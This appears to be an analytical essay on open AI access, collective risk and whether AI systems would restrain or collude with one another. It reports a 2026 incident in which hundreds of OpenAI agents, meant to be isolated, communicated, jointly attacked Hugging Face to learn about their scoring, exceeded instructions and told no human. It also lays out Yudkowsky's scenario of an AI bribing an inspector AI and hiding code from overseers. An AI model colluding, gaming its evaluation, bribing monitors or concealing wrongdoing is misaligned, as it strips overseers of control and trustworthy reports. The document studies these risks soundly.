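Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such a position would act alone less often. One way to follow it is to hold a vote. Suppose that five laboratories each have the same 16% chance of misjudging a release, whether it is harmful (V = −1) or beneficial (V = +1). If any of them can go ahead alone, a harmful release happens 58% of the time and a beneficial one almost always. If a majority must agree, a harmful release happens 3% of the time and a beneficial one 97% of the time. If all five must agree, harmful releases almost disappear, but 58% of beneficial ones never happen.

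The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one actor can block an action that the others support. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling", and one of their examples is the veto in the UN Security Council. Supporters of wide access can therefore fairly object to rules that let any one of several regulators block a model, because the most pessimistic regulator would decide for everyone. A veto might still be right for a model that could cause extinction, since losing many useful releases would be better than permitting a single fatal one.

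*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues for having more than one group control the same powerful AI. One group might accept a risk to everyone to advance its political aims. A second group that didn't share those aims would have a reason to object, because it would suffer from the same disaster. Involving more people reduces the risk here because they share the decision, whereas if each group had its own AI, each could take risks without the others' agreement.

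An actor can also allow for the curse without consulting anybody, by estimating the action's value on the assumption that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, each member of a group of two should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, argues that the curse is therefore not a flaw in collective action as such. This is right about ideally rational actors, but a real laboratory would need to know roughly how many others faced the same choice, and to discount its own optimism when publishing was also good for business.

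The main objection to conformity comes from history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Much progress came from people who acted against the opinion of their time. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority, which the curse helped to offset.

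The objection is stronger for ordinary models than for ones that could cause extinction. A few great successes may make up for many bad releases if society can recover from them, but they cannot make up for an error that kills everyone. The historical record also helps little in judging that danger, because nobody would be left to record such an error.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have a similar way of sorting public goods, which are things people benefit from whether or not they helped to pay for them. Jack Hirshleifer (1983) compared public goods that depend on the smallest contribution, the largest one or the total. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three cases with a city's defences. If an enemy will attack a wall at its lowest point, safety depends on the laziest builder, the "weakest link". If there are several walls and only the highest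 one matters, safety depends on the "best shot". If there is a single wall and its strength comes from everybody's combined work, safety depends on "total effort".

If one escaped AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, preventing escapes is a weakest-link good, because safety depends on the least careful actor. Having an AI that can stop an escaped one may be a best-shot good, because one strong defender could protect everybody. Repairing the world's software is closer to a total-effort good, which depends on everyone's combined work. Wide access helps most with repairing software and least with preventing escapes.

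Varian finds that as the number of people grows, reliability rises in the total-effort case and falls in the weakest-link case. It falls because a larger group is likely to contain somebody for whom taking care is unusually costly. If everyone has the same costs and benefits, reliability in the weakest-link case does not change with the group's size. Bostrom made a similar point in 2017, writing that a large enough pool of AI competitors would probably contain at least one team willing to build a superintelligence without adequate safeguards.

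People have more reason to free ride in the best-shot case, where most can leave the work to whoever has the most to gain relative to the effort, than in the weakest-link case, where their own neglect would lower everyone's protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this experimentally and found the least free riding in the weakest-link case and the most in the best-shot case. This is mildly encouraging about developers' willingness to take care, but a careful developer still gains nothing in the weakest-link model by being much safer than a careless rival. Varian shows that making people pay for every failure is not generally enough to solve this. The law would need to set a standard of care and hold people liable for falling below it.

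Many public goods lie between the extremes. Economists speak of "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones partly make up for it, and "better-shot" goods, where the second-best effort still helps. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) finds that suitable institutions can increase cooperation in both cases. Disease control is plausibly a weaker-link good, because good hospitals in one country cannot prevent an outbreak elsewhere but can reduce the number of deaths.

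### Rogue agents, pathogens and seizures of power

A rogue agent involves both formulas, since each additional AI might go rogue but might also stop another that does. Compare one AI that nobody could stop with ten that watch one another. Each goes rogue with a probability of 0.1, and a rogue overcomes the rest with a probability r. The risk is 0.1 with one AI and

1 − (1 − 0.1r)^10

with ten. The second figure is lower only if r is below about 0.105, so the other systems would have to stop a rogue about nine times out of ten for the ten to be safer than the one. With a hundred systems, they would have to stop it about 99 times out of 100, while with three systems, two times out of three would be enough.

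By this calculation, supporters of a balance of power need to show that the ability to stop a rogue improves at least as fast as rogues become more common. The calculation also assumes that the systems' flaws are independent. If all ten systems share a flaw that has a 0.05 probability of striking, the risk cannot fall below 0.05, because no loyal systems would be left to stop the rogues.

An engineered pathogen comes closer to the case where one failure is enough. Here N is the number of people who can use an AI, which may be far larger than the number of AI systems. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each user of a model has a one in ten million chance of releasing a catastrophic virus with its help. The risk would be about 10% with a million users and about 63% with ten million. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that publishing a model with an expert's knowledge of virology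 could enable unskilled people to make catastrophic biological weapons. A developer's single decision to publish would then change the chance of success for everyone who might try.

Defenders have the harder task when one attacker can win for the whole group and the defence is only as strong as its weakest member. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) analyses this kind of conflict and finds that the attacker who wins it need not be the one who wants victory most. This model fits computer attacks and perhaps biological ones, although vaccines can protect even people whose governments made no preparations.

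A disaster that starts with one person may not cause extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people live far apart and in different circumstances, so anyone who argues that a disaster would cause extinction must also explain why people could not adapt and survive anywhere. The risk of extinction is therefore lower than the risk of a release calculated for ten million users, unless every such release would kill everyone.

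The case for wide access is strongest for seizures of power, because the people attempting one must defeat or win over most of those who could resist. Bostrom (2017) accepts that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. But giving more people powerful AI also increases the number who might try to take over, so the comparison with a rogue agent applies again. If an army, the police and the courts all relied on the same hosted model, whoever secretly controlled it could disable all three at once. This would be a common-cause failure, even though the institutions looked independent.

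### Where the formulas break down

Both formulas treat p as fixed while N changes. But in a race, competitors may take less care as their number grows, as in the model summarised in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a company that counts only its own losses deploys too early even if it judges the danger correctly.

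The risk also depends on how people respond to warning signs. *Safety Cases* (2024) uses the second formula for a company that runs many AI systems, but calls it a "naive model". A company that catches one system trying to copy its weights to an outside computer will watch similar systems more closely. Suppose that each attempt at a catastrophe has a 10% chance of success, and that the company catches any failed attempt and shuts down every similar system. The risk then cannot exceed 10%, however many systems the company runs, because there is never a second attempt. This limit no longer holds if other people have copies that the company cannot shut down.

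AI systems can also affect one another directly. Bostrom cites the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when simple trading programs interacted in ways nobody expected, as a warning about what more capable systems might do together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found only six papers connecting the two fields on whether individually safe AI systems are also safe together. A rogue AI might hack other systems or persuade them to join it, so systems with no flaw in common could still fail together. Testing each system alone would not reveal this danger.

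## Whether AI systems would restrain one another or act together

A balance of power among AI systems protects people only if the systems that still work oppose the one that has gone wrong. They might instead help it, bargain with it or ignore it. Bostrom considered in 2017 whether rival AIs would reliably restrain a rogue one, and found the idea "quite problematic as an argument for openness".

### Bostrom's doubts

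Bostrom argues that having many AIs does not guarantee that any of them will act in people's interests. He compares them with modern humans, who once shared the planet with other hominid species. Competition between groups of modern humans did little for the other species' long-term prospects, since two tribes could be enemies without either having a reason to protect the Neanderthals. The analogy is limited because developers try to build AIs that serve people, whereas nobody designed early humans to look after Neanderthals.

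Bostrom also objects that AIs built from one template might all contain the same flaw, which would remove most of the benefit of having several, as the common-cause calculation showed. Even if the AIs were different and none could seize control, he doubts that a balance of power between them would last. One AI or a coalition might make a technological breakthrough that gave it a decisive strategic advantage. A single collapse may be permanent, so the balance would have to hold every year. With a 1% chance of collapse each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century.

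Bostrom also describes how a world of many AIs might go well. Each AI would have a different goal, and none could take over alone or with allies. They would compete for customers and investors by offering people good deals, as companies do. But companies operate under a state that enforces contracts and punishes theft. Without a state powerful enough to regulate the AIs, he thinks it is doubtful how long the balance would last or how people would fare under it.

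His less attractive comparison is with seventeenth-century Europe. The AIs would be the stronger states, and human populations would be small principalities that sought safety by siding with the winning coalition. A principality could survive this way only as long as a stronger power found it useful.

Even in the future where competition among AIs serves people best, people need a state that can overpower the AIs it regulates. That state would probably need very capable AIs of its own, and those AIs would have to be trustworthy.

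Bostrom finds it unclear whether having many AIs would be better or worse than having one. He suggests giving this question less weight than the effect of openness on a leading developer's ability to slow down.

### Accidents, conflicts and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of AI systems can fail. In miscoordination, the systems have compatible goals but get in one another's way. In conflict, they have different goals and harm each other or bystanders in pursuing them. In collusion, they cooperate in ways people do not want, as when pricing programs together keep prices high.

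If AI systems can exchange messages and make binding promises, they are less likely to clash or go to war, but they can also conspire more easily. People who rely on a balance of power need AI systems that will oppose a rogue system without fighting over everything else.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 shows how a group can fail without hostile intent. According to the report by two US regulators, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to account for 9% of recent trading, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the investor's program sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared, and prices fell sharply within minutes.

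Each program followed its instructions, and the trouble came from how they interacted. The exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Similar feedback between military systems would be more dangerous, because a pause might come too late and nobody might have the authority to impose one on both sides.

Bostrom notes that advanced agents might have more effective ways to coordinate than humans do. Hammond and colleagues list conditions that make group failures more likely, including unequal information, an inability to make credible promises, and selection pressures that favour undesirable behaviour. Several of these conditions arise in any competitive market, so they can occur even if none of the systems is a paperclip maximiser.

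### Yudkowsky's argument that people would be left out

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) makes a stronger claim than Bostrom. He argues that if humanity shared the world with 20 superintelligences that had different goals, the natural outcome would be that the superintelligences "cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Humans could not join them, he argues, because humans cannot reliably reason about a superintelligence's code.

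The reference to code comes from a branch of game theory. Suppose two players must each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player gets more by betraying, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each, although they could have had 2.

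Now suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they choose. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays. Two copies of this program would cooperate and get 2 each. Neither owner gains by secretly changing their copy to betray, because the other copy would detect the change and betray it too.

This fails if the programs differ even slightly. LaVictoire and colleagues (2014), whose work Bostrom cites, studied a more flexible program, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, by which a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

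If it is provable that both programs cooperate, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate itself. The proof system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate, and they do. The programs don't need trust, past dealings or a court to punish defection. A person could not take part on the same terms, because a person can neither show others a readable decision procedure nor check a superintelligence's.

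Yudkowsky applies the idea to a plan for making AIs check each other. In his example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. People ask a second AI to inspect its designs, without knowing that this one wants paperclips. The designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves its designs, even if it doesn't know what the inspector wants. An inspector that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve the designs. Alternatively, the designer could hide code in its design that people would miss but a sufficiently intelligent inspector would notice. The code would create a new superintelligence that would visibly divide the universe between the two AIs.

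Whether the inspector accepts the bribe depends on its goals. As in the choice between trade and attack, a large enough prize can justify very poor odds. Suppose half the universe would hold a trillion times as many paperclips as people would ever let the inspector make, and a failed plot would yield none. Then even with a one in a billion chance of success, the plot would produce a thousand times as many expected paperclips as honest work. But if the inspector's only goal is to judge each design correctly, a share of the universe has little value to it, and approving a dangerous design would defeat that goal. The example is therefore persuasive only if both AIs already have hidden, open-ended goals. If training seldom produces such goals, most inspectors will have no reason to accept the bribe.

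The argument also assumes that the AIs can verify each other's commitments. Yudkowsky stresses that nobody understands what goes on inside current models, but he expects more capable systems to overcome this. He says they could reason about probable versions of each other's code without having the exact text.

Open weights might make it easier for AI systems to act together. Outsiders cannot easily inspect a model whose weights stay on a company's servers, but any AI with enough computing power could study a model whose weights are published. It would still have to confirm that its partner was running the published version unmodified. Transparency between AI systems would help people look for hidden goals, but it could also help the systems make deals that exclude people.

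### Drexler's reply

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to look more like a large collection of services than the mind of a rational agent pursuing its own goals. He says that studies of superintelligence have typically imagined such an agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. In a collection of services, one system might design a protein, another might check the design, and others might develop new services. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), he said that "agents are not central, they are products". People could still build agents for particular jobs, but would not need one all-purpose agent to get the benefits of superintelligence.

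Drexler argues that collusion is fragile even among superintelligent systems if people set them up in the right way, and that doing so is fairly natural. The systems can have different designs, knowledge and tasks, and they need not share memories or be able to message one another privately. Some can have the job of finding mistakes in the others' work. To deceive people, the systems would all have to settle on the same lie without a chance to plan it together, and none could have more to gain by exposing the lie than by going along with it.

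The common-cause calculation also applies to the checkers. If each has a 20% chance of reporting a dangerous plan, there is about a 1% chance that none of twenty independent checkers will report it. If the twenty are copies that always make the same choice, that chance is 80%. A conspiracy is therefore much easier to sustain in a pair, such as Yudkowsky's designer and inspector, than in a large and varied group.

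Yudkowsky could answer that sufficiently advanced checkers would not decide independently. If each can predict what the others will do, and all gain from the plot, the chance that any of them reports it might be close to zero. In his words, a system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent". Adding more checkers would not help if each gained enough from joining the plot.

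Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree mainly about AI systems' goals. The AIs Yudkowsky describes all have goals for the future of the universe, so they have something to trade. Drexler describes systems whose only goal, if they have one, is to complete their current task. An AI that designs proteins and has no goals beyond delivering a design would gain nothing from a share of the universe, and intelligence alone would not change that.

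One might object that the important tasks cannot be divided in this way. Running a company or a military campaign requires someone to form long-term plans and adapt them when things go wrong, and any service able to do that would in effect be an agent. If so, dividing the work into services only moves the alignment problem to the planning service without solving it.

Developments since 2019 give some support to both men. Language models can answer expert questions in almost any field without pursuing a plan from one conversation to the next, as Drexler would expect. But companies have turned these models into agents that work for days at a time. Whether superintelligent systems remain services depends partly on what people choose to build.

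Drexler and Yudkowsky also differ over how much people will control the way AI systems interact. Drexler's safeguards require people to choose varied systems, keep their information separate and reward them for exposing mistakes. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to find ways of coordinating that their operators neither foresee nor recognise. This is hard to settle by argument, because whenever Drexler proposes another barrier, Yudkowsky can say that a superintelligence would get around it.

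Drexler's reply supports wide access less than it may seem to. Open models could supply some of the variety he wants, since people can train them in different ways and for different purposes. But if anyone can run an AI, nobody is in a position to keep the systems' tasks and information separate. Some users will join models together, give them lasting memories and tell them to pursue ambitious goals. His safeguards would be easiest to apply within an organisation that controlled all the systems involved, which could come from several developers.

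### How alike the models are

If Drexler's checkers are to be independent, they must not all make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure this in existing models by giving them the same questions. Simply counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two very accurate models will agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would explain. In simplified form, their measure is

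similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If they are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%. When both are wrong, they choose the same wrong option a third of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is about 0.57, on a scale where 0 means they are no more alike than independent models and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

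Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that a model grading other models' answers gives higher marks to models similar to itself, even after allowing for differences in ability. This matters for any plan for AIs to supervise other AIs, because a supervisor is most likely to overlook the mistakes it would have made.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one public set of test results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models picked at random among the wrong options of a four-option question, they would match 33% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made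 similar mistakes even when their developers and architectures were different.

Ten developers may not provide ten independent checks, because their models learn from much of the same human writing and the companies use similar training methods. Openness may make AI systems more alike, as Bostrom feared, since many smaller developers start from the same few published models.

Some of the rise in similarity may also come from the tests themselves. Some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and some answer keys contain mistakes. As models improve, they get fewer of the ordinary questions wrong, so faulty questions make up more of their remaining "errors", and good models will agree on those.

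Models that give the same wrong answers in an examination don't necessarily share a tendency to turn against people. Two models might both misremember a date but behave differently when someone tries to switch them off. Anthropic's blackmail experiments are more direct evidence, since models from all the major developers behaved alike in them. The results show that models from different companies can share a bad tendency, but not whether they would help one another, because each model acted alone.

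### What the Hugging Face agents did

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated with one another in July 2026, although the company had meant to isolate them. It also reports that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face and at least one declined. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the dangers of advanced AI.

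Many of the other 500 agents may not have been running during the attack, so it would be wrong to conclude that they refused. Among the agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, and hardly any agents acted as a check on the others.

However, about 95% of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. They had similar tasks, and many had the same reason to cheat, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Their behaviour is good evidence for Bostrom's warning about copies, but much weaker evidence about whether a model from Anthropic or Google would have joined them, or about how systems would behave if their tasks put them in competition.

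The agents did not need the kind of cooperation that Yudkowsky describes. They sent one another messages, which people could read afterwards, and most did not verify anyone's code. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at the busiest time. Ninety-seven of the agents hoped to learn about the program that would score their work, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could give more than one reason, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Most of the agents apparently joined because they thought the attack would serve an aim they already had.

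Loyalty to the group also played a part. Agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and some agreed to experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. The investigators noticed no free riding, which is surprising if each agent is seen as maximising only its own score. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations. This could explain the behaviour, but the investigators did not examine the possibility. If training is the cause, developers might be able to reduce the behaviour by changing the training, though customers who want teams of agents will want them to cooperate.

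Some agents restrained others. One asked for the group's consent to email a researcher and request access to data. Another objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get around security, and the first agent dropped the idea. But the objector probably took part in the attack as well, and the group's standards did not forbid the attack. One agent admitted in its reasoning that the attack was outside its instructions and went ahead anyway, noting "peers doing it".

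None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling one. Some decided that reporting was not their job. Others saw no easy way to contact anyone and did not look for one, and some reported their concerns to the group instead. A balance of power requires AI systems that notice wrongdoing and act on it, but many of these agents noticed it and did not act. Giving agents a clear way to report, and training them to use it, might lead more of them to act.

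The group was also less unified than a single agent would be. Some agents ignored instructions to wait, one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it took a risky step, and another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. These are cases of miscoordination in Hammond's sense. They suggest that present systems are far from Yudkowsky's perfectly coordinated superintelligences, although the agents still carried out an attack together.

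Drexler argued that collusion is fragile when AI systems are varied and cannot easily conspire. These agents were nearly identical, and they found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to prevent it. The incident therefore does not refute his claim, which depends on those conditions, but it shows that a leading developer can fail to maintain them and not notice straight away.

The investigation also shows that it is difficult to have one model judge another. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, to review them. They found that it often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. Another copy, asked to recheck the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern,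 because the other agents had approved the action. The investigators found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but could not rule it out.

A stronger test of a balance of power would give models from several developers conflicting tasks and an easy way to alert people, then count how many reported a rogue model and how many joined it. If most models from other developers reported it, Yudkowsky's prediction would look less plausible for systems at that level of ability, though Bostrom's worry about copies would remain. Superintelligent systems might still behave differently.

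### Losing influence without a conspiracy

People could lose control even if no AI rebelled and no two AIs conspired. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people in order to function. Companies need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all the work better and more cheaply, these institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them.

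The process does not require any person or AI system to be malicious. A company that lets an AI make its decisions may grow faster than one that waits for its managers to decide. Competitors would then have to do the same or lose business. A government that relies on AI may react more quickly than its rivals, and one that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from a strike or a tax revolt. People could object at each step, but organisations that acted on their objections would be at a disadvantage.

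Changes in one area also weaken protection in others. Voters might ask their government to restrain the economy, but companies that had grown rich from AI could pay for lobbying, and AI systems might write much of what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity's loss of influence could become irreversible, and they count an irreversible loss as an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom described a related process in 2017, in which independent owners keep multiplying their digital workers. If a digital worker costs $1 an hour to run and brings in $10, every owner has a reason to add more. Competition among the added workers drives down what each can earn, until another one would bring in only the $1 it costs. A person who needs $8 an hour to live could then no longer earn a living doing the same work.

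If one country limited the number of digital workers or protected their welfare, owners could move them to another. Bostrom thought this could happen quickly because software crosses borders more easily than people do. His main concern was the welfare of the digital workers, who might have experiences that matter morally, but the same competition would also reduce the value of human labour.

The obvious reply is that people would still own the AIs. A retired person earns nothing from work but can live on a pension, and a population that owned highly productive machines could be far richer than today's. Zuckerberg's plan to give everyone an AI that shares its user's goals would strengthen this reply, because people would have excellent advisers trying to stop them from becoming powerless. Such an AI could explain what was happening to its owner's influence, help people organise, and look for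 laws that would protect their influence.

This is a serious objection to the idea that the process is inevitable. It is strongest if people act while governments still depend on them, since laws on ownership, taxation and the use of AI in government would be easier to pass then. But good advice does not remove competition. Each person's AI might truthfully tell them that everyone would be better off if people kept making the important decisions, but that they would fall behind if they were the only one to do so. The advisers would have to help people reach and enforce an agreement, including between countries.

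Ownership also depends on institutions that respect it. A pensioner can live without working because the law protects the pension, and voters, courts and police support the law. If AI systems did most of the work of those institutions, people's property would depend on how those systems treated its owners. This loss of influence could lead to extinction if the people or machines in charge came to want the land, energy and food that everybody else needed to survive.

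Wide access could both reduce and increase this danger. It could spread the income from AI more evenly and give more people a capable advocate. It would also create more competitors, each under pressure to hand over decisions to AI before the others did. A monopoly would reduce that pressure because its owners could wait, but everyone else might lose their influence much sooner.

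## Open release, competition and the option to wait

An AI laboratory that stops to make its system safe may lose its lead to a competitor that does not stop, whereas a monopolist could wait without that risk. Bostrom made this his main argument against openness in 2017.

### What a lead is for

Bostrom uses "openness" to mean that developers release their source code and publish their algorithms and ideas as promptly as they can, which goes well beyond open weights. Openness makes developers more equal, so more of them will be near the front when somebody is about to build the first superintelligence.

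He worries about this because part of the mechanism that controls an AI might depend on details nobody knows until the AI is nearly finished. In his example, designing, building and testing that part takes six months after everything else works. A developer with a twelve-month lead could do the work and still finish six months ahead of its nearest rival. With a two-month lead, it would finish four months behind a rival that skipped the work. If that rival also stopped, a third developer might go ahead. The more developers there are, the harder it is for them all to agree to wait.

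A lead can also let a developer adopt safety measures that make its AI perform worse without falling behind its rivals. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If, for illustration, developers doubled the speed of AI every six months, a leader four months ahead could accept a safety measure that made its system about 1.6 times slower and still keep level with its rivals. It would need a head start of more than three years to absorb a hundredfold slowdown. Bostrom hopes the sacrifice might be temporary, since the leader could use the time to find a safety method that reduces performance less, or to organise enough global coordination to stop others from launching faster, less safe systems.

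He thinks openness has smaller drawbacks when advanced AI is still far off. Ideas that developers publish now would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so publishing them does little to reduce the eventual leader's advantage. A developer could therefore start out open and close later. But many people favour openness because they want a guarantee that nobody will monopolise AI, and a developer that can stop sharing at the critical moment doesn't provide one. Openness might also become a habit or a public commitment that a developer cannot easily abandon when it needs to.

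Bostrom also sees some safety benefits in openness. Outsiders who can study an AI may notice dangers that its makers have missed. He thinks a team can fool itself about an AI's safety more easily than about its abilities, which it tests all the time, so outside critics might improve safety more than they speed up progress. Competitors also have less reason to hurry if they expect a share of the benefits whoever wins. He therefore wants developers to be as open about safety techniques, values and goals as they can without revealing too much else.

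Waiting also has a downside, because almost 1% of the world's population dies each year and a superintelligence might save many of those people. Somebody who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably accept a higher risk of extinction to get it sooner, though this argument doesn't show that the risk is any lower.

### Two doctors and an email

Scott Alexander gave a more vivid version of the argument on his blog Slate Star Codex in December 2015, a few days after OpenAI's launch. He begins with an invented history in which members of a 1920s elite fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They develop a bomb that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine, but a mistake in building it destroys the whole hemisphere. They send instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres have been destroyed.

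Alexander thought OpenAI's founders were wrong to focus on a "Dr. Evil" who might use a superintelligence, because he doubted that anyone could control the first one well enough to use it. He worried instead about a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because skipping the tests saves years. Dr. Good can win only with an advantage, such as having all the best researchers on his team. If he publishes his results, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on a superintelligence while Dr. Good is still testing.

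The testing takes time because an AI that behaves well when it is as intelligent as a cow may not behave well when it is far more intelligent than a person. Alexander points out that Google Maps, after years of work by excellent engineers, still occasionally sends drivers towards a cliff. Google can fix the program afterwards, but a superintelligence with a similar fault might prevent anyone from fixing it.

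The argument depends on a fast takeoff and on safety being difficult. Even if progress is slow and AIs are easy to control, Alexander doubts that anyone would need OpenAI's plan, because a government that saw a company become a quarter as powerful as itself would probably act. Only a very rapid rise could outrun the government. If an AI rose that fast and still obeyed its owner, Dr. Evil would be a real danger, and nobody should be giving him the research. This is a good answer to people who fear a company, but it does little to reassure people who fear the government, since it relies on the government to intervene.

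The essay soon reached OpenAI. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, who led the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent it to Elon Musk and warned him that open source was not "some sort of panacea" and might increase the risk. The exchange became public in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, summarised the essay for Musk. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happened and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous with access to overwhelming amount of hardware".

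Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) quoted the central lines in its defence against Musk's claims, as evidence that Musk had understood this from the start.

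Sutskever's plan to share early and stop later is close to the policy Bostrom analysed the following year, and it has the same weakness. Weeks earlier, Altman had told a journalist that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. People who took this as protection against a monopoly could not have known that one of the founders regarded openness as temporary.

### A race in which everyone takes risks

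*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build the first powerful AI as a mathematical game between n teams. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides who wins when µ is large, but a weak team can win by taking risks when µ is small.

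Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, at an expected cost of d/n. The gain and the cost balance when

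s = µ/(en),

or when s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%.

The careless doctor wins Alexander's race because he is careless. Here, all the teams cut their safety by the same amount, so the most capable team still wins, as it would have if everyone had been perfectly safe. The race changes only how dangerous the winner is. With two teams, an agreement to take full precautions would double each team's expected gain, but each would be tempted to break it.

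The teams choose differently if they know more about capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak and smaller ones if it is strong, since a strong team will probably win anyway. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the runner-up limits how safe the leader can be. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it with a level just below 0.2, and would prefer an almost 20% chance of success to letting the leader win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.3, equal to its lead. In general, that level is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

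The formulas give these risks of disaster when µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. At an enmity of 0.5, full information is safer than private information, where each team knows only its own capability. But with full enmity and µ = 2, two teams run a 42% risk with full information and a 33% risk with private information.

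More teams usually mean more danger, but they reduce it when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

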